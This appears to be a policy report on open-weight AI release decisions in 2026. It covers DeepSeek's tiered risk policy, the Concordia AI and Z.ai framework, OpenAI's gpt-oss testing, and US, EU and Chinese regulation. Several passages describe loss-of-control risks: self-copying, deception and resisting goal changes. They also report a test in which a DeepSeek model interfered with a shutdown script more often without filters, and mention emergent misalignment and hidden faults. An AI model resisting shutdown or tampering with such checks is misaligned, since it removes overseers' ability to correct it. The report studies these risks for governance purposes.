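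The case for releasing weights seems strongest for models well behind the leading ones. Researchers were still using Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 in 2026, long after attackers had better models to choose from. Most of the research described here used models with at most 120 billion parameters, so it did not require the release of any trillion-parameter agent.

The best argument for releasing the largest models is that some problems may appear only in them. The two models that consistently became misaligned after training on insecure code were among the largest of the 12. Small models also can't work on a task for a day, so they are poorly suited to studying how an agent's behaviour changes over a long run.

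Vetted researchers could do some of this work without a public release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that some weights might be made available only to verified recipients. This would reduce the risk of misuse, but laboratories would have to agree to it. Even AISI's team, which works for a government institute, didn't have Claude's weights for its replication. Restricting access would also exclude many of the students and independent researchers who now do this research.

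Closed laboratories could provide better evidence with fairly little effort. Outside teams could publish predictions based on open models, and the laboratories could repeat the experiments on their own models and report every result, including the failures. The laboratories could also state in their safety reports which outside findings changed their training.

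## How developers decide what to release

Until autumn 2026, most Chinese developers published their models' weights with little public evidence that they had tested the models for dangerous abilities. Several have since cut hacking material from training data or delayed releasing weights, and DeepSeek has written down when it would keep a model closed. All these measures are voluntary, and outsiders have hardly tested them.

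### What developers used to publish

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies had released in recent years. Only 3.6% of them, about 31 models, came with published safety test results, according to the Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. The percentage probably overstates the companies' carelessness, because a set that large must include small or slightly altered versions that nobody would test separately. A company may also test a model and keep the results private, but private results don't help anyone deciding whether to use the model.

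Developers sometimes published safety test results long after releasing the weights. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and described its safety tests in detail in a *Nature* paper that September. According to tech360.tv, R1 scored slightly above average on six safety benchmarks, but DeepSeek found it "relatively unsafe" without the company's external risk controls. By the time the paper appeared, people had been running downloaded copies without those controls for eight months.

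DeepSeek's statements about training data were also general. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. This doesn't show which hazardous subjects, if any, DeepSeek filtered out.

### Less hacking data, fewer weights

Moonshot removed data on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and Tencent limited Hy4 to defensive security material. Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Alibaba and Tencent said they would reduce their advanced models' ability to attack computers because of the risks of open release, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

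Filtering training data so that a model never learns to attack systems makes it less useful to security teams, even if they use the developer's own service. Withholding the weights instead lets the developer leave the ability in and watch who uses it. Experiments on small models support filtering for biology, but it will probably achieve less for hacking, which relies heavily on general programming skill.

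No independent group appears to have published a test of Moonshot's or Tencent's cuts. A reasonable test of Moonshot's would compare K3.1 Pro with K3, whose weights are also public. K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. Testers could run both models through that attack, fine-tune both on the same hacking exercises, and repeat the attack. They would need more than ten attempts, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. Its chance of failing 29 times in a row is below 5%.

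Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after launch, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model. Alibaba doesn't appear to have published its flagship's weights, although it has released the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B. This is weak evidence of caution, because Alibaba also kept earlier flagships closed, and a company that withholds weights can charge for every use of the model. Removing data from a model's training set is somewhat better evidence, because it can make the product worse for paying customers.

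Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages because the model's abilities could help both defenders and attackers. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.ai then gave more users access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave some defenders a head start, but GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's hacking test, and attackers can now download it. Tse and colleagues present the release as a good example, but they don't report what the partners found or whether Z.ai changed the model as a result. Three contributors to their framework work for Z.ai.

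### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on 3 December 2026. The company remains committed to open weights, and considers them useful for research, innovation and outside scrutiny. The policy covers four risk areas:

- Cyberattacks, mainly the ability to launch them on a large scale.
- Chemical and biological risks, where a model makes it easier to design, obtain, spread or use such weapons.
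- Harmful manipulation, through persuasion or deception of large groups or of people who make important decisions.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. This includes a model copying itself, deceiving people, resisting changes to its goals, seeking power, or building and improving AI systems on its own.

*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) describes three questions that DeepSeek asks in each area before release: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Inclination matters most for loss of control, because a model might be able to copy itself but never try. It matters less for cyberattacks, where a person can supply the intention.

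The policy requires separate approvals for hosted access and for releasing weights, even if a model is already available on DeepSeek's website. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will switch off its service filters and run tests in all four areas on every model it plans to release openly.

DeepSeek compares each model with the strongest model anyone can download and with leading closed models available through an API. It does this separately for each risk area, because a model that is mediocre overall might still be unusually good at hacking. If m is the model's ability in one area, O that of the best open-weight model and F that of the closed frontier, the tiers are:

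L1 if m < O

L2 if O ≤ m < F

L3 if m ≥ F

DeepSeek can host an L1 model and release its weights after routine checks. For an L2 model, IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* lists a red-line analysis, strict mitigations and explicit approval. DeepSeek must also complete the unfiltered tests and consider a phased release before publishing the weights. It can publish an L3 model's weights only if the red-line analysis shows a sufficient safety margin and the company records this internally.

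A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The company bases its red lines on the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The four areas have five kinds of red line because the framework separates chemical from biological risks. The analysis covers where people would use the model, who might cause harm with it, and what it enables them to do. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

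The unfiltered tests may underestimate what a model can do. Switching off service filters doesn't remove the refusals trained into the model, so a tester could mistake a refusal for inability. OpenAI avoided this with gpt-oss by training the model to stop refusing before testing it. Tse and colleagues consider it necessary to test a frontier model under hostile fine-tuning before any open release. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy don't mention such tests, although the company may run them anyway.

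### A hypothetical release

Suppose DeepSeek builds a new agent and scores it out of 100 in each area. These scores are invented to show how the comparisons work. In practice, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits.

| Risk area | New agent | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 64 | 58 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 41 | 47 | 66 | L1 |
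| Harmful manipulation | 70 | 61 | 69 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 35 | 40 | 52 | L1 |

The agent is as capable of manipulation as the best closed models, so DeepSeek must apply the L3 rule to its weights, even though the agent is unremarkable in two other areas. DeepSeek could still approve a hosted version if its filters and account controls reduced the risk enough.

Before releasing the weights, DeepSeek would have to consider what somebody could do with an unfiltered copy. A political group might use it to hold millions of personal conversations before an election. If DeepSeek concluded that the agent was still well short of its red line for manipulation, it would record the margin and send the release to its ethics committee. Otherwise, it could retrain the agent to be less persuasive. If the manipulation score fell to 60, that area would drop to L1, but DeepSeek would still have to meet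 the L2 conditions because of the agent's hacking ability. Those conditions also require the committee's approval.

The developer could also wait for other releases to lower its agent's levels. If a closed competitor scored 75 in manipulation three months later, the original agent would fall from L3 to L2 in that category. If another developer released an open-weight model with a hacking score of 66, the agent would fall to L1 for cyberattacks. The agent would then face fewer checks despite being just as dangerous as before.

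### Judging each release by the last

Nobody can recall published weights, so the highest level of ability available from open-weight models in a given area can only rise. Each time a release raises that level, later models of the same ability therefore face less scrutiny before release.

Releasing a model is easy to defend in terms of marginal risk if attackers can already download an equally capable one. Keeping the new model private would hardly protect anyone, and it would deprive researchers and defenders of something useful. A sample safety framework from METR (2025) uses similar logic for security. Some of its protections for unreleased weights apply only to models at least as capable as an open-weight model already on the market.

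But small increases in capability can add up. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 for hacking and each new release beats it by 4 points. After five releases the score is 80, although no release was more than 4 points better than what was already available. A developer that looked only at the latest step might approve all five. Tse and colleagues warn about this accumulation and want developers to review regularly whether the overall trend has changed what is safe to release.

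DeepSeek's red lines should limit this, because they don't depend on what competitors have released. At L2 and L3, the company has to assess whether the model comes too close to an unacceptable outcome. But L1 models don't need a red-line analysis, so if a less careful developer published a model that crossed one of DeepSeek's red lines, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker but still dangerous one after routine checks.

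The standard can also lead to more caution. If Moonshot's and Tencent's data cuts succeed, the best open-weight hacking ability will rise more slowly, so DeepSeek's next model is more likely to need extra scrutiny. One company's restraint can affect others, but only if nearly every leading developer takes part, because one very capable release is enough to raise the reference level.

A more serious problem is that comparing models by ability leaves out cost. TeamT5 thought hackers were avoiding Kimi K3 because it was too expensive to run. A DeepSeek model that was slightly worse at hacking but cost a tenth as much to run would be L1, yet it might lead to far more attacks. The same applies to a model that fits on a home graphics card when the strongest one needs a data centre. DeepSeek could fix this by comparing what an attacker could achieve with each model on a fixed budget, such as $100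 of computing, as well as each model's best score.

The L3 boundary also moves as closed models improve. By the time an open-weight model matches GPT-6 Astra at hacking, closed models will probably be better still, so DeepSeek would place the open-weight model in L2. Its strictest rule would apply only if the model had fully caught up with closed models in at least one risk area. L2 still requires a red-line analysis and approval, so this isn't necessarily a loophole, but L3 may matter less than the headlines about it suggest.

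However, measurement errors could lower the L3 boundary. DeepSeek can test American closed models only through services that refuse many dangerous requests. If it counted those refusals as failures, it would underestimate the most capable closed models and place more of its own models in L3, erring on the side of caution.

A fixed standard avoids most of these problems but can become outdated, because an ability that is dangerous today may be much less so once software companies have repaired the flaws it exploits. It makes sense for developers to decide how much to test a release by comparing it with other models, as DeepSeek does, but every leading model should also have to pass a check against fixed red lines.

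### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework for developers of open-weight models near the frontier. Tse and colleagues use four dimensions to decide how much risk is too much:

- The deployment environment (E) is where and how people use the model. With open weights this ranges from hospitals to private machines that nobody supervises.
- The threat source (T) is whatever could cause harm, including attackers, operators' mistakes and the model itself. Potential attackers range from ordinary users with published jailbreaks to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's.
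- The enabling capability (C) is what the model makes possible. For open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning.
- Societal resilience (R) is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through good cybersecurity or checks on DNA orders.

A release crosses the threshold when E, T and C together create more risk than R can absorb. Tse and colleagues recommend judging the dimensions together rather than testing each one separately. Publishing the weights makes E more permissive and adds threat sources, so an open-weight model crosses the threshold at a lower level of ability than a hosted model would.

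DeepSeek's red-line analysis uses the first three dimensions but not resilience, though the company does consider how open weights might help defenders. Leaving resilience out simplifies the analysis, but it could lead DeepSeek to treat an ability the same way before and after defenders have prepared for it. Resilience is also hard to use, because Tse and colleagues write of the "receiving society", but people everywhere can download the same weights. A model might be tolerable where hospitals update their software promptly and disastrous where they don't. A cautious developer would have to judge the release by some of the least prepared places, and the framework doesn't explain how to do this.

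The framework then sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if somebody removes the safeguards, so the developer can release the weights. For a yellow-zone model, the developer might offer only hosted access, give vetted researchers the weights or release the model in stages. The developer suspends the release of a red-zone model.

Open release is hardest to manage in the yellow zone, because identity checks, filters and monitoring don't carry over to a downloaded copy. DeepSeek's promise of "strict" mitigations for an L2 release has the same problem, since only changes to the model itself would stay with the copy.

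Tse and colleagues also want developers to estimate a model's "safety gap" before they start training it. The safety gap is the difference in the model's dangerous ability with and without its safeguards. They cite evidence that the gap grows with model size, so a developer planning a much larger model can't assume that its current safety training will be enough.

Like DeepSeek, they decide how much scrutiny a model needs by comparing it with the closed frontier. Models well below the frontier need only simplified evaluation, while those above it need the most intensive testing and an outside audit. They also recommend new tests whenever the training data, architecture, tools or type of release changes significantly. Retesting is especially important for agents, because a model that was harmless as a chatbot may become dangerous when it can run commands.

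### Why only one includes loss of control

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They plan to add it if such evidence appears. Their framework focuses on what changes when a model becomes downloadable and supplements Framework 2.0, which already covers loss of control.

DeepSeek's policy covers hosted models as well as downloadable ones, so it has to address whether a model is dangerous at all. A system that resisted shutdown would be a problem on DeepSeek's own servers, even if nobody else had a copy. The two documents therefore don't directly contradict each other.

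Still, the case for leaving it out of an open-weight framework now looks weaker. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate V4-Pro-0813, an updated version of V4, and that the results came out on 25 November. In the shutdown test, the model interfered more often without a provider's filters, which suggests that a downloaded copy could behave worse than a hosted one.

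However, tampering with a script in a test is very different from escaping human control. Closed models can also cause harm, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed, and openness might help outsiders find such tendencies early. The shutdown result doesn't settle the question, but it justifies testing for loss of control before an open release, particularly for agents that can run commands and rent computers.

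### How OpenAI decided on gpt-oss

OpenAI also used both a fixed standard and a comparison when deciding to release gpt-oss. It checked that its deliberately retrained version stayed below the "High" level of risk and added little to what existing open-weight models could do.

| | OpenAI, gpt-oss | DeepSeek's policy | Concordia AI and Z.ai framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Deliberately retrained to be dangerous | Service filters off | Tampered with in many ways |
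| Fixed standard | Below "High" | Red lines, for L2 and L3 | Red lines |
| Comparison | Existing open models, and OpenAI's closed o3 | Best open and closed models | Existing tools and closed models |
| Loss of control | Not in the retraining tests | Included | Left out |
| Who decides | OpenAI | DeepSeek, with its committee for L2 and L3 | Each developer |

OpenAI published its tests, which were more demanding than the ones DeepSeek describes. But OpenAI was deciding whether to release one model it fully controlled, while DeepSeek has promised to follow a procedure for all its future models. DeepSeek's policy also covers manipulation and loss of control, which OpenAI's retraining tests didn't.

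All three approaches give the developer considerable discretion. OpenAI set its own "High" level, and DeepSeek's red lines rest mainly on expert opinion and an international discussion still at an early stage. This is understandable, because nobody can reliably calculate how many attacks would result from releasing a model with a given hacking score. But with this much discretion, two reasonable committees could make opposite decisions based on the same results.

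### What makes developers keep their promises

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes DeepSeek's internal policy and the committee that enforces it. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs, who come from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts when necessary. The members work for a company that wants its models to be popular, and some of them help build or sell those models.

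DeepSeek requires the people who evaluate safety to be organisationally independent of those who manage releases. That should make it harder for a product manager to change an inconvenient result, but the committee that approves releases hears from both groups and can still approve the release.

Outsiders can check some of the policy. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek must state in future model cards which risks it evaluated and why it published the weights. But the company hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models, so the public might learn that a margin exists but not how large it is or who disagreed.

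DeepSeek can also change the policy easily. It will review the policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*. On 4 December, a day after publication, 观察者网 found that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website, and relied on copies that users had saved. The removal doesn't show that DeepSeek has abandoned the policy, since it may be correcting the document, but the policy doesn't strongly bind the company if it can withdraw it within a day.

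The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework is guidance, so developers can adopt parts of it or ignore it. Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba could restore the hacking data or publish the withheld weights whenever they think it worthwhile. Testing gpt-oss doesn't commit OpenAI to running the same tests on another model.

Governments could make some of these promises binding. Chinese rules have so far mainly covered public online services within the country and have largely not applied to models published on international platforms. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that Beijing wants both openness and control but, as of August, hadn't decided how to balance them. China has since drafted export controls. Developers that expect stricter rules have good reason to show they can regulate themselves, which may explain part of the autumn's change.

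Customers and competitors can also put some pressure on developers. A bank might refuse to use a model whose card lacks the promised safety statement, and other laboratories can test published weights and embarrass a developer that missed something obvious. This pressure works better for faults that affect customers, such as weak resistance to prompt injection, than for abilities that mainly endanger other people. A customer who wants a good coding agent has little reason to pay more for one that is worse at attacking someone else's network.

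Developers could make their promises more credible with modest effort by giving an outside evaluator the weights a few weeks before release and letting it publish its conclusions, even if they are unfavourable. DeepSeek has already commissioned one outside evaluation. Its policy would be more credible if it required one for every L2 and L3 release and let the evaluator see the red-line analysis.

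## Government rules and proposals

As of early December 2026, neither the United States, the European Union nor China bans the release of open weights. The EU puts safety duties on developers of the largest models, open or closed. The US government has ordered its civilian agencies to stop using DeepSeek, but it leaves open-weight models out of its voluntary testing programme. China has drafted export controls but has not decided how strict they should be.

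A government can regulate the developer that trains a model, the host that runs it for others, the deployer that uses it, or the supply of hardware. Once people have copies of the model, rules for developers affect only future releases. Rules for hosts and deployers still work, but mainly on those who obey the law.

| Measure | Status | Lever | Effect once copies exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | In force | Developer | Little |
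| US order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies | In force | Deployer | Works on agencies and contractors |
| US rule on remote access to AI chips | Interim final rule, November 2026 | Hardware | Slows new training, not small copies |
| White House testing framework | Voluntary, unpublished | Developer | None, and leaves out open models |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Developer | Little |
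| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Developer | Little |
| "Kill switch" bill | Proposed | Developer or host | Reaches hosted copies only |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Advanced in Congress | Deployer | Works by persuasion |
| House chairs' recommendations | Proposed | Mainly deployer | Would work on agencies, contractors and infrastructure |
| Liability for US hosts of Chinese models | Considered in 2025, dropped | Host | Would work on US hosts only |
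| China's export controls | Draft, October 2026 | Developer | Little |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Mainly developer | Little |

### The EU's exemption and where it ends

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer that offers one in the EU must normally keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. An open-source developer is exempt from the first two duties if it releases the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Those two duties are meant to make models transparent, and an open release already makes much of the relevant information public.

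The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Publishing the weights doesn't remove the need for these duties, because a model that can attack networks can still do so after release.

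A common estimate of training computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

By this estimate, a model with 49 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, crosses the threshold after training on about 34 trillion tokens. One with 5.1 billion, like gpt-oss-120b, would need about 327 trillion, which is implausibly many. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore become quite capable while staying under the threshold, although reinforcement learning adds computation that the estimate leaves out.

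The exemption also depends on the licence. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't count as open source if it restricts large users or requires a separate commercial agreement for some uses. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Muse Spark Open therefore probably don't qualify, whatever their size. Small models under Apache 2.0 can get the full exemption.

The Act is strongest before release, when a developer can still change the model or keep it closed. Afterwards the Commission can fine the developer or order a recall, but a recall won't delete private copies. Someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with the Act acknowledges that they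 can hardly monitor open weights after release, and encourages them to concentrate on earlier safeguards, documentation and warnings to the companies that use the model.

### Talk of a ban in Washington

In 2025, American officials discussed four measures to restrict Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department could put Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence, or write supply-chain rules against their open models. Security agencies could publish a warning. The White House could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all four, but some of them had left by the time Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, and the idea of restricting Chinese models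 returned.

The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* reports, citing the New York Times, that senior officials then debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After an industry outcry, they turned to promoting American models instead.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is true for individuals, but companies such as banks and airlines would comply. A ban would therefore stop many honest users from using the models while barely affecting attackers.

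Pressure on hosts has a different weakness, because startups can move to other hosts. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the government would create just enough regulatory risk to make cautious companies give up Chinese models. In The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, he warns that scaring off the biggest cloud companies would "drive startups to sketchier providers". OpenAI would gain from less Chinese competition, but the warning is sound because the US government has no authority over most foreign hosts.

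### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July, technology companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Reported numbers of signatories vary widely because the list kept growing. The first reports gave 25, and Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), published the next day, gave 32. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) gives 77 around 27 July, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives 235 on 2 August. Microsoft's page lists more than 270 as of 3 August. A separate letter of 22 July, from more than 200 startups, also opposed a ban.

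The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accept that open release has risks, but argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see. The Hugging Face intrusion, in which closed models carried out the attack and an open one helped investigators, supports both points.

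Their comparison with open-source software is weaker. A programmer can read source code, find a faulty line and fix it for everyone who installs the update, but researchers can't read weights this way. AuditBench showed that tools that examine activations often miss hidden faults.

Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the US has, perhaps in secret. A ban on American companies using open weights wouldn't prevent that. He also worries that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. A ban wouldn't help with this either, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

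Amodei instead proposes tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. He also rejects the assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

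This argument is stronger for biology than for hacking, where defenders can sometimes fix a flaw within days. Mandatory tests could also stop individual open releases without a general ban. If testers found a dangerous ability, the developer of a closed model could add filters and account checks, while the developer of an open model would have to change the weights or withhold them. Open models would probably fail the tests more often, though for a reason related to the danger they pose.

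Critics say such rules would protect the companies that propose them. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Amodei concedes that testing would be effective only if it were global, including China, and thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible.

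Almost everyone in this argument has money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the machines, and signatories of the open-weights letter such as DoorDash save money by using open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do, signed within days. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three depend on. But Google and OpenAI also release open-weight models, so they had less to lose than Anthropic by supporting the letter.

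### Did the August framework exempt Chinese models?

President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release. On 4 August the White House gave AI companies the details in a closed meeting. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese open-weight models wouldn't have to be tested. Xinhua's Chinese-language service instead reported that the government had left out American open-weight models.

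The Axios and Xinhua reports on the framework are both probably right but incomplete. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that companies can submit closed models for review and that the framework expressly doesn't restrict open models after release, so it seems not to cover open-weight models from any country. The White House doesn't plan to publish the text, so outsiders can't confirm the exact wording. Xinhua, drawing partly on The Wall Street Journal, adds that officials might still review an open-weight model that made a large jump in ability.

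The exemption was a smaller concession to China than the word "exempt" suggests. The programme relies on companies that want good relations with the US government, and Moonshot had little reason to volunteer. The government can also test Chinese models without permission once the weights are public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. The exemption leaves a more important gap for American open-weight models, because their developers might have cooperated and changed a model before releasing it.

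### Rules for agencies and their suppliers

The clearest American rule in force applies to deployers. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) says the order took effect on 24 July, although the department didn't publish it until 20 October. Contractors covered by the relevant clauses must make a reasonable effort to find DeepSeek products in their government work, including in their subcontractors' products, and report any within three business days.

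The order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's models. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) gives the department's reasons, which include servers in China, data collected when users create accounts, and security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. These reasons apply much more to the hosted service than to downloaded weights. A contractor that runs the weights on its own isolated machines sends nothing to China, though the model could still have hidden faults.

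The order will be hard to enforce when a supplier has adapted and renamed a DeepSeek model, as Anysphere did with Kimi K2.5, because the contractor may not know where the model came from.

The House chairs want to go further. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* summarises the 12 recommendations in their report of 20 November. The chairs want Congress or the administration to bar all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop agencies' cybersecurity grants from paying for them. These rules could protect government data and power grids from flawed models, but they wouldn't affect someone using the same models to attack a grid.

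The chairs also propose a national open-weight initiative. Mint reports that it would combine public computing power, shared facilities for evaluating models and "lawful access" to leading American models for training. Uren supports it because he expects American companies to keep choosing Chinese models until they have a good alternative. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) also argues, on safety grounds, that the US should make safer open-weight models a national priority.

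Such a programme could help honest users, particularly if it funded better resistance to hijacking. American models aren't necessarily harder to hijack, since Nvidia's Nemotron did worst on Gray Swan's hijacking test. Even if a safer American model existed, attackers could still choose a less safe Chinese one, and a very capable American release would give them another option.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, is milder. It advanced in Congress on 1 September and would promote American open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from "foreign adversaries". Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* accuses the bill's supporters of double standards. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the matter, but its criticism has some merit. Warnings would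 be more useful to deployers if they covered every country's models and were based on published tests.

### Frontier bills and copied weights

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would apply to companies that have trained the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish a safety plan, admit independent auditors every six months, and disclose their risk assessments before each release. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. For three years, the draft would also stop states from regulating how companies develop models.

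These duties would apply to an open-weight release by Meta or Google at the right time. But a smaller company could publish an equally capable model without being subject to them, and American auditors would struggle to inspect a Chinese developer. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports. That money could pay for tests of open-weight models from any country.

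*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that have followed. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

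Pre-release approval suits open weights well because it comes while the developer still has the only copy. It would work poorly if officials approved a model based on its hosted version and the developer then published the weights. A sensible law would require a second approval before the developer publishes the weights, as DeepSeek's own policy does.

Liability is harder to apply. If a company strips the safeguards from a downloaded agent and the agent then breaks into a hospital's computer systems, a court would have to decide how much of the harm the original developer caused. Making developers strictly liable for harm from every later modification could lead companies with substantial assets to stop releasing open weights, while exempting developers entirely would give them little reason to test what a modified copy might do. A middle course would be to hold developers liable for failing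 to run reasonable tests.

Whether a government can shut down a model depends on who holds the weights. After the Hugging Face intrusion, House members introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Officials could use this power on a closed model. They had already directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*). They could also stop large American hosts from serving an open-weight model, but not a server in another country or a desktop in someone's home from running it.

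Hardware controls have a similar limit. In November the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule to stop Chinese companies from using restricted AI chips remotely through foreign data centres. If the rule works, it should slow the training of new Chinese models and make the largest ones harder to host, but it won't affect people who run Qwen3.8-27B on one graphics card.

### Why Beijing hasn't stopped open releases

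China's main rules for generative AI date from 2023 and deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. It let them release DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it evidently didn't consider those models an unacceptable risk. Open releases bring Chinese companies attention, talent and customers, and they undercut expensive American services. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI, but also for security and control.

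Webster doubts that fear of dissent will lead to a crackdown, because the Chinese state already monitors online platforms closely. A serious cyberattack using a Chinese model, or a demonstration that a model can help create a pathogen, seems more likely to change the government's mind. Even then, officials could require developers to filter training data rather than forbid open release. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted by Shen (2026), expects that China may decide some models are too dangerous to release as they approach Mythos's abilities.

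Officials may also believe they have time, because American laboratories will probably encounter new dangers first, and Chinese developers could then hold back their next models. This strategy is reasonable if the danger appears quickly and only in the newest models. But open models now trail closed ones by only a few months, and attackers may take longer than that to learn what a model can do. By then, a Chinese model with the same ability might already be public.

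The export controls that China drafted in October would give the government a formal way to intervene in open-weight releases. Publishing weights worldwide gives foreigners the technology just as selling it would, so an export licence could work as pre-release approval. The licence requirement would probably make developers more cautious even before the government refused anyone. But the draft isn't binding, and a final rule couldn't recall K3 or DeepSeek V4 and wouldn't cover new American or European releases. The national cybersecurity standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 has even less force because it is guidance, though regulators could later turn parts of it into binding standards.

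### Leave open models alone, or release them in tiers?

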